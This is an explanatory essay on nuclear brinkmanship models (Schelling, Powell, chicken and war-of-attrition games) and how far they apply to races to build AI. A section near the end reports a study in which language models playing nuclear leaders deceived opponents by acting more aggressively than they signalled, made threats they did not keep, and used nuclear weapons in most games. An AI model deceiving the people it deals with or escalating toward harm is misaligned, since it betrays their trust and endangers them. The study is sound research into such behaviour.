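# Nuclear brinkmanship models and how far they apply to AI races

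## Two contests in which both sides can lose everything

Brinkmanship means deliberately raising the risk of disaster for both sides to make a rival give way. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out its logic around 1960, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and game theorists have since turned his ideas into mathematical models. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now apply these models to the competition among companies and states to build more capable systems. An AI disaster could also strike every competitor, but the danger arises differently, and conclusions about nuclear crises may not hold.

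In October 1962 American reconnaissance planes photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island and demanded that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdraw the missiles. The blockade could not remove weapons that had already arrived, but it brought armed crews close together, where a frightened captain or a misread order might start a fight that neither government wanted. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, put Kennedy's implicit message into words: "The quarantine I have set in motion creates a risk of war." Khrushchev could end that risk by complying. Six days after the announcement he agreed to dismantle the missiles, in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

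Now suppose two companies are each building a more capable AI system. Each has planned months of safety work: tests for dangerous abilities, protection against theft, and research into whether the system does what its makers intend. Each also expects large rewards for finishing first. If one company cuts its safety work short, the other fears falling behind and does the same. Neither wants an accident, and neither is trying to frighten anyone. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) accordingly classes the AI race as a structural cause of danger, separate from malicious use, which it classes as intentional.

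There is some evidence that competitors behave like this. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race for supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up volunteers who chose each round between a safe step and an unsafe one that was 50 percent longer and paid more. Unsafe steps raised a player's own chance of a setback, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that a higher ceiling would make players more careful, but they found no difference between 60 and 90 percent. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe step just after their opponent had done so. Being behind seemed to have the same effect, though that result was weaker and depended on how the researchers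 set up the analysis. They found both patterns by looking through the data afterwards, so these are better read as hypotheses than as results.

Companies can also hold back. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, delayed pre-training its next model until at least January 2027 because of safety and security concerns (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the six-week delay was "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

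Kennedy used the danger over Cuba to put pressure on Khrushchev, with a demand and an assurance that the danger would fall if Khrushchev met it. In the AI race, the danger is a by-product risk, which rises because a competitor works faster or less carefully, with no intention of frightening a rival. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would change if the rival knew nothing about the danger. A blockade that nobody in Moscow had heard of would have put no pressure on Khrushchev, whereas a safety test that a company skips in secret adds as much danger as one it skips in public, and the company loses nothing by hiding it.

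### What each side stands to gain and lose

In both contests, W is the gain from winning, L the loss from conceding, and C the harm a disaster would do to each side. For the Soviet Union, W included prestige and a stronger bargaining position over Berlin, L was a public retreat, and C was nuclear war. For an AI company, W might be a dominant market position and L the loss of that position to a competitor. If both sides hold back, the payoff is zero.

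The examples with these letters use W = 1, L = 1 and C = 10, the values that Dixit and colleagues chose for Cuba. The units are arbitrary, but disaster is ten times as bad as conceding. In their model, each leader has a private C between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. A leader whose C is below 1 would rather have the war than concede, so one leader in ten never gives way. Dixit and colleagues call this "just a guess" and report that upper limits from 5 to 20 did not change their results substantially. The simpler games below fix C at 10 for both sides.

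Whether leaders take the gamble depends heavily on the ratio of C to L. In a hypothetical example from Hendrycks and colleagues, military leaders believe that a new AI weapon carries a 10 percent chance of human extinction, and that doing without it means a 99 percent chance of losing a war. If defeat is a loss of L = 1 and extinction a loss of C = 10, and we ignore any gain from victory, the expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1 with the weapon and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 without it, which is practically a tie. Leaders who regard defeat as nearly as bad as extinction would readily take the gamble.

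### Four games

In each of the following games two sides choose, without knowing the other's choice, between holding back and pressing on. In Cuba, holding back means conceding; in an AI race, it means doing the safety work in full. A side can end up in four positions, which have conventional letters:

- T (temptation): it presses on while the rival holds back.
- R (reward): both hold back.
- P (punishment): both press on.
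- S (the sucker's payoff): it holds back while the rival presses on.

How the two sides rank T, R, P and S determines which game they are in. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it can still be bad for both sides.

**Chicken** takes its name from a contest in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. The payoffs are ordered T > R > S > P, or W > 0 > −L > −C in terms of the stakes. In every table, the row player's payoff comes first.

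| | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Press on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Chicken has two equilibria without random choices. In each, one side presses on and the other holds back, and each side prefers the one in which it presses on. In a third equilibrium, both sides choose at random. If the rival presses on with probability x, holding back has an average payoff of −x and pressing on has an average payoff of (1 − x) − 10x. These are equal at x = 1/10, so each side presses on one time in ten and they crash one time in a hundred. Raising C, the loss from a crash, from 10 to 20 halves x and cuts the chance of a crash to one in four hundred.

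Chicken is the natural model of a nuclear standoff because a side that is certain its rival will stand firm does best to give way. Each side therefore benefits from looking determined.

**The prisoner's dilemma** swaps the two worst outcomes, giving T > R > P > S. Only the order matters from here on, so the tables rank outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
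|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Press on | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side does better by pressing on, whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or presses on (2 against 1). The only equilibrium is therefore for both to press on, although both would prefer mutual restraint. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) describes this dilemma in AI development. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, includes a military version in which a defence minister would like a verifiable limit on autonomous weapons for both countries, would like even better to accelerate while the rival obeys the limit, and most fears being the only one to obey it. Intimidation is useless here because convincing the minister that the rival will press on only gives him a reason to do the same.

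**The stag hunt** has the order R > T > P > S.

| | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Press on | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can leave to catch a hare alone. In the version in *Towards Logically Sound Natural Language Reasoning with Logic-Enhanced Language Model Agents* (2024), each hunter gets 5 for the stag, while a hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 and a partner left waiting gets nothing. Mutual restraint, where both wait for the stag, is an equilibrium because neither gains by leaving a partner who stays, and mutual rushing, where both chase hares, is also an equilibrium because neither wants to wait alone. A side that abandons restraint does so out of mistrust, and reliable information about the rival's intentions can be enough to restore restraint.

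In the game sometimes called harmony, restraint is best whatever the rival does. This requires only that R > T and S > P, as in the order R > T > S > P.

| | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Press on | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two crews are digging toward the same seam in a mine where gas may have gathered. Lamps make the work faster, but any flame may blow up the whole mine. A crew should leave its lamps unlit if they add more danger than the speed is worth, even when the other crew's lamps are already burning. A second set of lamps would add no danger if the first were certain to cause an explosion. But if each crew's lamps add enough danger to outweigh the speed whatever the other crew does, the only equilibrium is for both crews to leave their lamps unlit, and neither needs a threat or a promise to get there.

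*GT-HarmBench* pairs brinkmanship with chicken, capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. These pairings are starting points, because which game an actual AI race resembles depends on how much danger remains once one side slows down.

### Chicken played over time

The table for chicken reduces a crisis to a single choice. In a real crisis, each side has many chances to give way and must decide how long to hold out. Game theorists call such a contest a war of attrition. Waiting hurts both sides, and whoever holds out longer wins the prize. An example is two firms that lose money every month in a market with room for only one.

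In the version that Dixit and colleagues built for Cuba, each side risks disaster by waiting. At each step either side may concede, which ends the game with the payoffs in the chicken table. If neither concedes, there is some probability of disaster. If disaster does not strike, the game moves to the next step, where the probability is higher. Neither side controls these probabilities or knows the other's C. Small risks add up quickly. Three steps with risks of 1, 5 and 10 percent make a total chance of disaster of about 15 percent (1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90). Leaders who dread war most concede early, so a rival who is still defiant after several steps probably has a low C.

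The model assumes that a concession ends both the game and the danger. This is plausible, though not certain, for a blockade, but much less plausible for two companies that are each building a dangerous technology, because the company that did not concede is still building.

### A disaster that falls on everyone

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, a player who took risks endangered only their own winnings. The AI disasters that matter for a comparison with nuclear war can harm careful developers as well as careless ones, along with people who took no part in the race. Hendrycks and colleagues describe, among other possibilities, people losing control of AI systems more capable than themselves, and automated weapons escalating a false alarm into a war before anyone can step in. At the extreme, these disasters include human extinction and other catastrophes from which humanity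 could not recover.

The probability of such a disaster is disputed, and there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) therefore work out what follows at different levels of risk. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, both firms face a chance of a disaster that ends their profits for good. If the risk is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, much as in the stag hunt. At high levels only restraint is an equilibrium, as in the game where holding back is always best. Two people who disagree about the probability of disaster may therefore also disagree, without noticing, about which game the developers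 are playing. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

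## How a risk of disaster becomes a threat

Kennedy could hardly have convinced Khrushchev that he would start a nuclear war unless the missiles left Cuba, because both men knew the Soviet Union would strike back. In the units of the last section, each side loses 10 in a war and 1 by conceding, so a president who carried out such a threat would lose 10 to avoid losing 1, and a rival who knows this has no reason to believe him.

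In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling wrote that some threats are credible without support. When Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody thought he had first calculated whether fighting would be worthwhile. Britain's declaration of war over Poland, however, was a policy choice, and the government might have chosen differently. Threats that depend on such choices need support, and a few will look like bluffs whatever the threatener does.

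One way to support a threat is commitment, which means giving up the option of backing down. The usual example is a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver watches. Kennedy tried to commit himself in his address of October 22, when he promised a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union if any nuclear missile was launched from Cuba against any nation in the Western Hemisphere. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*, Schelling compared this promise of "automaticity" with the doctrine of controlled and flexible response, which Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had explained less than six months earlier. A machine that retaliates without human approval would remove a president's option to change his mind after such a promise, but it would also respond to a false alarm.

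### Threatening a chance of war

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener starts a process that may end in disaster and that he does not fully control. He only has to convince others that he would accept some risk of war, not that he would choose it. Suppose disaster would mean a loss of 10 and conceding a loss of 1. A 5 percent chance of disaster is then an average loss of 0.5, which is smaller than the loss from conceding. Even a leader with nothing to win might therefore run that risk to avoid conceding, and his rival can see why.

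Schelling compared the two sides to climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. If the edge is clearly marked, the footing is firm and neither climber gets dizzy, one can't frighten the other by walking up to the edge, because jumping would kill them both. Loose pebbles and gusts of wind make an accidental fall possible, and Schelling wrote, in a passage quoted by Dixit and colleagues, that "one can credibly threaten to fall off accidentally by standing near the brink." A climber can step closer or stand on one foot, and each move makes it more likely that both will fall. The climber who can bear more risk gets his way, which is why Schelling described such a crisis as a competition in risk-taking.

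Dixit and colleagues give two reasons to limit the size of a threat, even though a threat that works never has to be carried out. The rival may defy the threat, or the disaster may happen by mistake even though the rival complied. A sensible threatener therefore uses the smallest threat that will work. If the only available weapon is enormous, he can reduce the threat by making the disaster possible rather than certain. Dixit and colleagues call this "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". The leader tries to set how likely the disaster is but leaves to chance whether it happens.

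### What the threat needs

Such a threat works only if the rival sees the danger, knows what to do to end it, and finds it harder to bear than the threatener does. Some of the danger must be outside the threatener's control, yet the rival must believe that complying will end it. The Cuban crisis illustrates most of these conditions and what happens when one is missing.

A risk of disaster becomes a threat only when it comes with a demand. During the Cuban missile crisis, General Curtis LeMay, without Kennedy's knowledge, sent nuclear bombers past their usual turning points to where Soviet radar would detect them. The flights raised the danger, but no demand came with them, and Khrushchev only protested. Kennedy's blockade did come with a demand, though at first without a firm deadline. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* explain that a deterrent threat doesn't need a deadline, because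 the threatener sets up a trip wire and waits for as long as the opponent stays behind it. But a rival who must undo something already done can stall, or move ahead in steps too small to provoke a response, which Schelling called salami tactics. Kennedy saw this difficulty on the day of his speech: "I don't think we're gonna be better off if they're just sitting there." On the second Saturday of the crisis he demanded an answer within 12 to 24 hours, but Khrushchev had apparently decided to withdraw before that message reached him, and so not because of the deadline.

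A risk of disaster puts pressure on a rival only if the rival knows about it. On the same Saturday, the crew of a Soviet submarine approaching the blockade line considered firing a nuclear torpedo when the American navy challenged them. This may have been the most dangerous moment of the crisis, but it put no pressure on Kennedy because the Americans did not know about the torpedo. What people know also shapes their estimates of the risk. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst in one of the American working groups, and his immediate superiors put the chance of war between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Kennedy put it at 20 percent when the blockade began, and later, by one account, at between one in three and even. Ellsberg afterwards accepted the higher estimates because he had not known how much control the leaders were losing. Seibt (2026), writing for the US Army War College,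 suggests that a threat that leaves something to chance might deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but calls the strategy precarious because it relies on Chinese leaders' calculations and assumptions.

For the threat to work, the risk of disaster must be higher than the rival will accept but no higher than the threatener will. Each side's limit is its critical risk, the probability of disaster at which standing firm and conceding are worth the same to it. Suppose Khrushchev would concede at any risk above 10 percent and Kennedy at any risk above 20 percent. A 15 percent risk would then make Khrushchev concede but not Kennedy. If the limits were reversed, any risk high enough to make Khrushchev concede would be more than Kennedy would accept.

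On October 26 the danger may have been too low to make Khrushchev settle. That morning he offered to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, but he toughened his terms later in the day. According to Dixit and colleagues, he was encouraged by conciliatory articles in American newspapers and by the American navy's mild enforcement of the blockade, since it had boarded only one ship. An air strike would have been much more frightening, but Kennedy was wary of it, partly because some of the missiles might already have been ready to fire.

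A risk of disaster works as a threat only if the leader making the threat lacks full control over the danger. If Kennedy could have stopped every dangerous process at will, Khrushchev could have waited for him to do so. Schelling held that the uncertainty "must come from somewhere outside of the threatener's control". During the Cuban missile crisis, a local Soviet commander read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended and shot down an American reconnaissance plane. The American navy mostly followed its standard blockade procedures, although McNamara had explicitly told it to use gentler ones. Dixit and colleagues conclude that the risks were rapidly escaping both leaders' control. A leader who loses that much control can no longer keep the danger within the range that makes the threat useful.

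The threat needs to come with an assurance that the danger will end if the other side gives way. Khrushchev had little reason to remove the missiles if Kennedy might attack anyway. Kennedy addressed this worry by promising not to invade Cuba, but he had to restrain his own side to keep the promise. The American military chiefs still wanted an air strike after Khrushchev gave way, and the two governments did not settle the details until November 20.

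A threat that relies on possible loss of control is hard to combine with an assurance that the opponent will be safe if they yield. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) illustrates this with the 1757 siege of Fort William Henry in North America. The French general Montcalm warned the British defenders that once his cannon opened fire, he might be unable to restrain his Indigenous allies. The British held out for another week, then surrendered on a promise of safe passage. The allies, who had joined the campaign for plunder, did not accept the terms, and some of them attacked the retreating column, causing dozens of casualties. Montcalm's warning was believable because he had little control over his allies, which also left him unable to keep his promise.

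### The rationality of irrationality

A leader who seems reckless may frighten rivals whom a sensible leader could not, so appearing irrational can be rational. Schelling called this the rationality of irrationality. Richard Nixon tried it during the Vietnam War and named it the madman theory. According to his chief of staff, he wanted the North Vietnamese to hear that "we can't restrain him when he's angry". In October 1969, Nixon sent eighteen bombers armed with thermonuclear weapons to circle near Soviet airspace.

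Nixon's plan to seem mad failed. Nguyen Co Thach, a senior North Vietnamese diplomat, later explained that Hanoi could see American troops going home step by step, which made Nixon's threats weaker and weaker. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, concluded that Nixon was not a strong leader. Hanoi took the madness for a calculated act, but Pauly and McDermott point out that a convincing act might also have failed. A target who believes that the other leader is truly out of control has no reason to expect him to stop after getting what he wants. Schelling also wrote that a government that has to look responsible "can hardly cultivate forever the appearance of impetuosity" on its gravest decisions.

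### Leaders who never let go of the decision

Pauly and McDermott agree with Schelling that brinkmanship works by creating a risk of disaster, but they think he was wrong about where the chance comes from. An accident cannot start a nuclear war unless somebody decides to respond with nuclear weapons. The political scientist Robert Powell had argued from this that if both sides can retaliate after any attack, and both leaders stay rational and in control, neither will take the last step to nuclear war, so nothing is left to chance.

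Pauly and McDermott argue that leaders' decisions are themselves uncertain. Leaders keep their authority over the weapons, but nobody can be sure how they will use it when they are angry, humiliated or afraid. In their version of the cliff analogy, a climber roped to a rival slips and lands on a ledge, perhaps hurt, and must choose between climbing back up and going further down. The rival has reason to worry about which the climber will choose.

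They describe three ways for chance to enter:

- Accidents force leaders to choose under stress. Leaders tend to overestimate their control over events, and they also tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, so they may take a local commander's blunder for a deliberate attack.
- Leaders may lose control of themselves. Anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them more cautious. People also want revenge, even when it gains them nothing.
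- Other people may act without the leader's approval. An officer with authority to fire may use it, or an opponent may respond to a limited attack by crossing the nuclear threshold.

Diplomats have sometimes appealed to emotion in this way. In 1973, during a war in the Middle East, Dobrynin told the Americans that Soviet leaders "have become so angry, they want troops". In 1991 US Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that the American people would "demand vengeance" if it used chemical or biological weapons. These remarks show that officials think anger makes a threat more believable. They do not show that the threats worked, and Pauly and McDermott do not claim that they did.

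If the argument is right, brinkmanship needs much less loss of control than Schelling required. A leader does not need to hand the decision to a machine or to junior officers, because it is enough that the rival cannot predict how the leader will react. But a risk of the right size is harder to arrange this way, because a leader can order more or fewer patrols but has no comparable way to set the chance of losing his temper. Besides agreements to remove the most dangerous weapons, Pauly and McDermott therefore recommend requiring two people at every point in the chain of decision, checking orders more slowly, and keeping hotlines open between rivals.

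Pauly and McDermott choose cases that illustrate their argument and do not test it against cases that might contradict it. They also overstate how much they differ from Schelling. In their own table, they credit him with naming panic, madness, false alarms and misread intentions as sources of risk, so their contribution is mainly to explain how these work.

Pauly and McDermott's reply to critics is less convincing. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser, two political scientists, have written of a "brinkmanship myth" because leaders in crises usually try to keep control. Pauly and McDermott respond that scholars are looking for evidence in the wrong place, since chance is present even when leaders try to avoid it. That may be so, but a crisis can be dangerous because people have tempers, without any leader raising the danger on purpose. Brinkmanship requires a leader to do so deliberately, and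 showing that it happened requires evidence of the leader's intent.

### Simulated crises between language models

Historians rarely have a full record of leaders' thinking, and they cannot run a crisis twice. As a substitute, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

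On every turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intended action and privately chose a real one, which could be different. They picked from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities, and neither saw the other's choice in advance. Payne also built in accidents: whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the model whose action was replaced learned that the escalation was an accident.

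The table gives the main results for each model. An action matched its signal if the two were close on Payne's escalation scale. The win counts exclude games that models played against themselves.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Action went beyond signal | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Action fell short of signal | 11% | 15% | 26% |
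| Games in which it used nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Wins in games without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins in games with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Claude's deception was the most systematic. At low levels of conflict its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time, but at higher levels most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its opponents could see its recent record but did not adapt.

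At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, usually in limited strikes. All-out nuclear attacks happened three times. Gemini chose one, and the other two happened when GPT-5.2 picked a lower option and an accident escalated it to an all-out attack. These two cases come closest to Schelling's slipping climber, because GPT-5.2 took a step that carried a risk of something worse.

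Payne counted 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 percent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude 34. GPT-5.2 often failed to follow through, yet its threats worked about as often as Claude's. In games without a deadline, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would show restraint and took advantage of it. When GPT-5.2 faced certain defeat at a deadline, it escalated sharply, and opponents who had dismissed its warnings lost. This fits the idea that rivals give way only to dangers they believe in. But Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

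None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest move any of them made was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices. However, the instructions pushed the models away from concessions. In one scenario, they were told that backing down would look like weakness and drive allies away, and in another that failing to strike first meant certain destruction.

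The rules also leave out much of what makes Schelling's threat work. On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model could therefore win by escalating without frightening its opponent, whereas Schelling's climber gains nothing by moving near the edge unless the other one gives way. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. A side could launch such an attack alone without that outcome, even though Schelling's climbers are roped together so that a fall by one endangers both.

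Gemini came closest to Nixon's strategy. It described its unpredictability as a tool in 29 percent of its turns, against 14 percent for Claude and none for GPT-5.2, and it won only 4 of its 12 games against other models. This is consistent with Nixon's failure, but Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, with a style that was "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini repeated that phrase when explaining its choices. The models were probably also trained on Cold War writing about strategy, so their talk of credibility and resolve is weak evidence that Schelling's logic follows from the situation itself.

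A simulation of this kind could still test parts of the theory. Researchers could run the same crisis hundreds of times, changing only whether the opponent knows that accidents are possible, or whether a concession ends the danger. Payne's 21 games are too few for that, and he says they cannot establish statistical confidence in all his findings. Applying the results to human leaders would be harder. Payne suggests that language models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. If Pauly and McDermott are right, fear and anger also make the chance of disaster put pressure on leaders, so a contest between players without those emotions would leave out what needs testing.

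## How much risk each side will accept

To calculate the highest risk that Kennedy or Khrushchev would have accepted, suppose that a side that stands firm wins the crisis unless disaster strikes first, and let r be the probability of disaster. Standing firm then has an average payoff of (1 − r)W − rC, and conceding has a certain payoff of −L. Standing firm is better when

(1 − r)W − rC > −L, or r < (W + L)/(W + C).

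The fraction on the right is the critical risk. With W = 1, L = 1 and C = 10, it is 2/11, or about 18 percent. At that level of risk, a side that stands firm has a 9/11 chance of gaining 1 and a 2/11 chance of losing 10. Its average loss is 1, the same as if it conceded.

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines resolve with the same formula, so a side's resolve is its critical risk. W + L is how much better winning is than conceding, and W + C is how much better winning is than disaster. Only the ratio of the two matters, so the units and the choice of which outcome to count as zero make no difference.

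| | W | L | C | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1 | 1 | 10 | 18% |
| Larger prize | 2 | 1 | 10 | 25% |
| More painful concession | 1 | 2 | 10 | 27% |
| Nothing to win | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Worse disaster | 1 | 1 | 20 | 9.5% |

An extra unit of L raises resolve slightly more than an extra unit of W, because a side that concedes always loses L, while a side that stands firm gains W only if no disaster happens.

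A threatener can therefore lower a rival's resolve by making the concession less painful, as Kennedy did for Khrushchev with his promises about Cuba and the missiles in Turkey. If those promises cut Khrushchev's loss from conceding (L) from 1 to 0.5, his critical risk fell from 18 to 14 percent, and a smaller danger was enough to make him concede.

The formula can also be used to infer C from the risk a leader accepted. By one account, Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even. If W and L were both 1, a leader who knowingly accepted a one-in-three risk must have had a C of at most 5, and one who accepted an even chance must have had a C of at most 3. It is hard to believe that Kennedy thought nuclear war only three to five times as bad as a diplomatic defeat. He may have given the numbers loosely, or he may have thought that conceding over Cuba would only postpone the danger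 to a later crisis. The formula leaves out the second possibility, because in the formula a side that concedes loses L and faces no further risk.

### Why leaders stop well short of their limit

The formula also assumes that the rival is sure to give way, which a leader rarely knows. Suppose instead that one more step carries a risk r of disaster. If no disaster happens, the rival gives way with probability q, and otherwise the side that took the step gives way itself. The step is worth taking when

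(1 − r) × q × (W + L) > r × (C − L).

The left side is the chance of winning multiplied by the improvement over conceding. The right side is the chance of disaster multiplied by how much worse disaster is than conceding. With the usual values and a rival who is certain to give way, the highest acceptable risk is again 18 percent. It falls to 10 percent if the rival gives way half the time, and to about 2 percent if the rival gives way one time in ten.

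A state's resolve is the greatest risk it would run if doing so guaranteed victory, but nothing guarantees victory in a real crisis. In an example Powell worked out in 2003, each state thinks the other's resolve is equally likely to be above or below 10 percent. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent, because beyond that point the added danger outweighs the small improvement in its chance of winning.

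The political scientist Richard Betts described Schelling's strategy as a "risk-maximizing approach", and the historian Marc Trachtenberg also took it to mean that leaders would be eager to outbid each other in risk. On this reading, history is evidence against the theory, because leaders in nuclear crises have usually been cautious. Powell replies that a leader in a brinkmanship crisis can hate every increase in risk and still press on, because backing down looks worse. He points out that Trachtenberg's own account of the Cuban missile crisis fits this description. In that account, American officials accepted some risk of nuclear war and consciously manipulated it to limit Soviet options.

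Powell's reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test. A leader who accepts a 1 percent risk may have a resolve of 10 percent and doubts about the rival, or a resolve barely above 1 percent and a rival who looks ready to give way.

### A crisis move by move

If both sides knew which of them had more resolve, there would be no crisis. The less resolute side would know that its rival could always create more danger than it was willing to accept, so it would give way at the start rather than run some risk for nothing and give way later. Powell therefore built his late-1980s models around uncertainty about resolve.

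*Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell, 1987) treats a crisis as a series of moves between states under mutually assured destruction (MAD), where each can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. A challenger begins by making a demand or leaving things as they are. If it makes a demand, the defender can quit, escalate or launch an all-out attack. Quitting ends the crisis. Attacking brings certain retaliation, so it is always worse than quitting. Escalating creates an autonomous risk, a chance of disaster that neither side decides on. If no disaster follows, the challenger faces the same choices at a higher level of risk, and so on. *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship* (Powell, 2009), the online edition of a chapter from his 1990 book, distinguishes the options short of all-out attack by how much autonomous risk each one creates.

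Each state knows its own resolve but not its rival's, much as a poker player sees only their own cards. The book's appendix, *Some introductory notes on game theory*, explains the method with a poker game in which players get one card each, black beats red, and a player must bid or fold. A player with a red card may bid in the hope that the other will fold, and a state can bluff about its resolve in the same way.

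A small example, simpler than Powell's models, shows how to find an equilibrium. The defender has the usual values, so its resolve is 18 percent. The challenger's leader may be bold, with the same values, or timid, with C = 40 and a resolve of about 5 percent. The defender thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the leader is bold. If the challenger makes no demand, both sides get zero. If it does, the defender's resistance carries a 5 percent risk of disaster, the challenger's next escalation 10 percent, and the defender's next escalation 30 percent.

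The solution starts from the end and works backward:

- The defender will not take the 30 percent step, which is above its resolve. If the crisis gets that far, it concedes.
- A bold challenger will therefore take the 10 percent step, because it expects to win afterwards. A timid one will give up.
- A defender who resists the demand will therefore beat a timid challenger and lose to a bold one. Resisting has an average payoff of 0.45 against a timid challenger and about −2.3 against a bold one, compared with −1 for conceding at once. It is worthwhile only if the probability that the challenger is bold is below about 53 percent.

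In equilibrium, timid challengers bluff by making a demand 30 percent of the time. If they never bluffed, a demand would prove that the challenger was bold and the defender would always concede, so timid challengers would want to bluff. If they always bluffed, the probability of a bold challenger would still be 25 percent after a demand and the defender would always resist, so timid challengers would prefer to stay quiet.

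To see why, imagine 1,000 challengers. All 250 bold ones make a demand, and so do 225 of the 750 timid ones. Of the 475 demands, 250 come from bold leaders, which is 53 percent, the level at which the defender is indifferent between resisting and conceding. The defender uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs based on what the challenger does. Its estimate of the probability that it faces a bold leader rises from 25 to 53 percent when the challenger makes a demand, and to 100 percent if the challenger escalates after the defender resists.

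The defender resists about one demand in four. A timid leader gains 1 if a bluff works. If the defender resists, the timid leader has a 5 percent chance of losing 40 and a 95 percent chance of backing down and losing 1, for an average loss of 2.95. The gains and losses from bluffing therefore cancel out when the defender resists about 25 percent of the time.

The game has another equilibrium, in which nobody makes a demand because the defender would assume any challenger was bluffing and resist. Since nobody makes a demand, nothing corrects that belief.

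In longer crises, beliefs shift gradually. Powell's 2003 model allows resolve to take any value, and a state can rule out more of the low values the longer its rival holds out. In one of his examples, a state initially thinks the rival's resolve is equally likely to be above or below 10 percent. Under the probability distribution he uses, the chance that it is above 20 percent starts at about 35 percent. Once the crisis has lasted long enough to rule out values up to 10 percent, that chance is about 71 percent. The rival now looks much less likely to give way soon, while the danger keeps rising, and eventually one side quits.

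### Why the more resolute side can lose

*Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) models brinkmanship between two states that are uncertain about each other. In this model, the state with the greatest resolve may lose, and greater resolve can make a state less likely to win and can also lower its average payoff. Powell calls it misleading to describe brinkmanship as a contest of resolve.

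In the bluffing example, the less resolute side can win. A timid challenger has a resolve of 5 percent and the defender has 18 percent, yet three in four of the challenger's bluffs succeed. The defender concedes because it cannot tell a timid challenger from a bold one, and resisting a bold one would be a mistake. A state's beliefs about its rival's resolve can therefore matter more than the rival's actual resolve.

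Greater resolve can also backfire. Suppose the timid leader comes to fear war less, so that C falls from 40 to 20 and resolve rises from 5 to 9.5 percent, and suppose the defender knows this. The leader still won't take the 10 percent step, so the added resolve doesn't help once the defender resists. But the leader now fears bluffing less, so the old rate of resistance no longer deters it. In the new equilibrium the defender resists about 34 percent of demands instead of 25 percent. Bold leaders on the same side meet this extra resistance too, and their average payoff falls from about 0.60 to 0.46. The example fits a result from Powell's 1987 paper, that some states are more likely to escalate against a rival with greater resolve.

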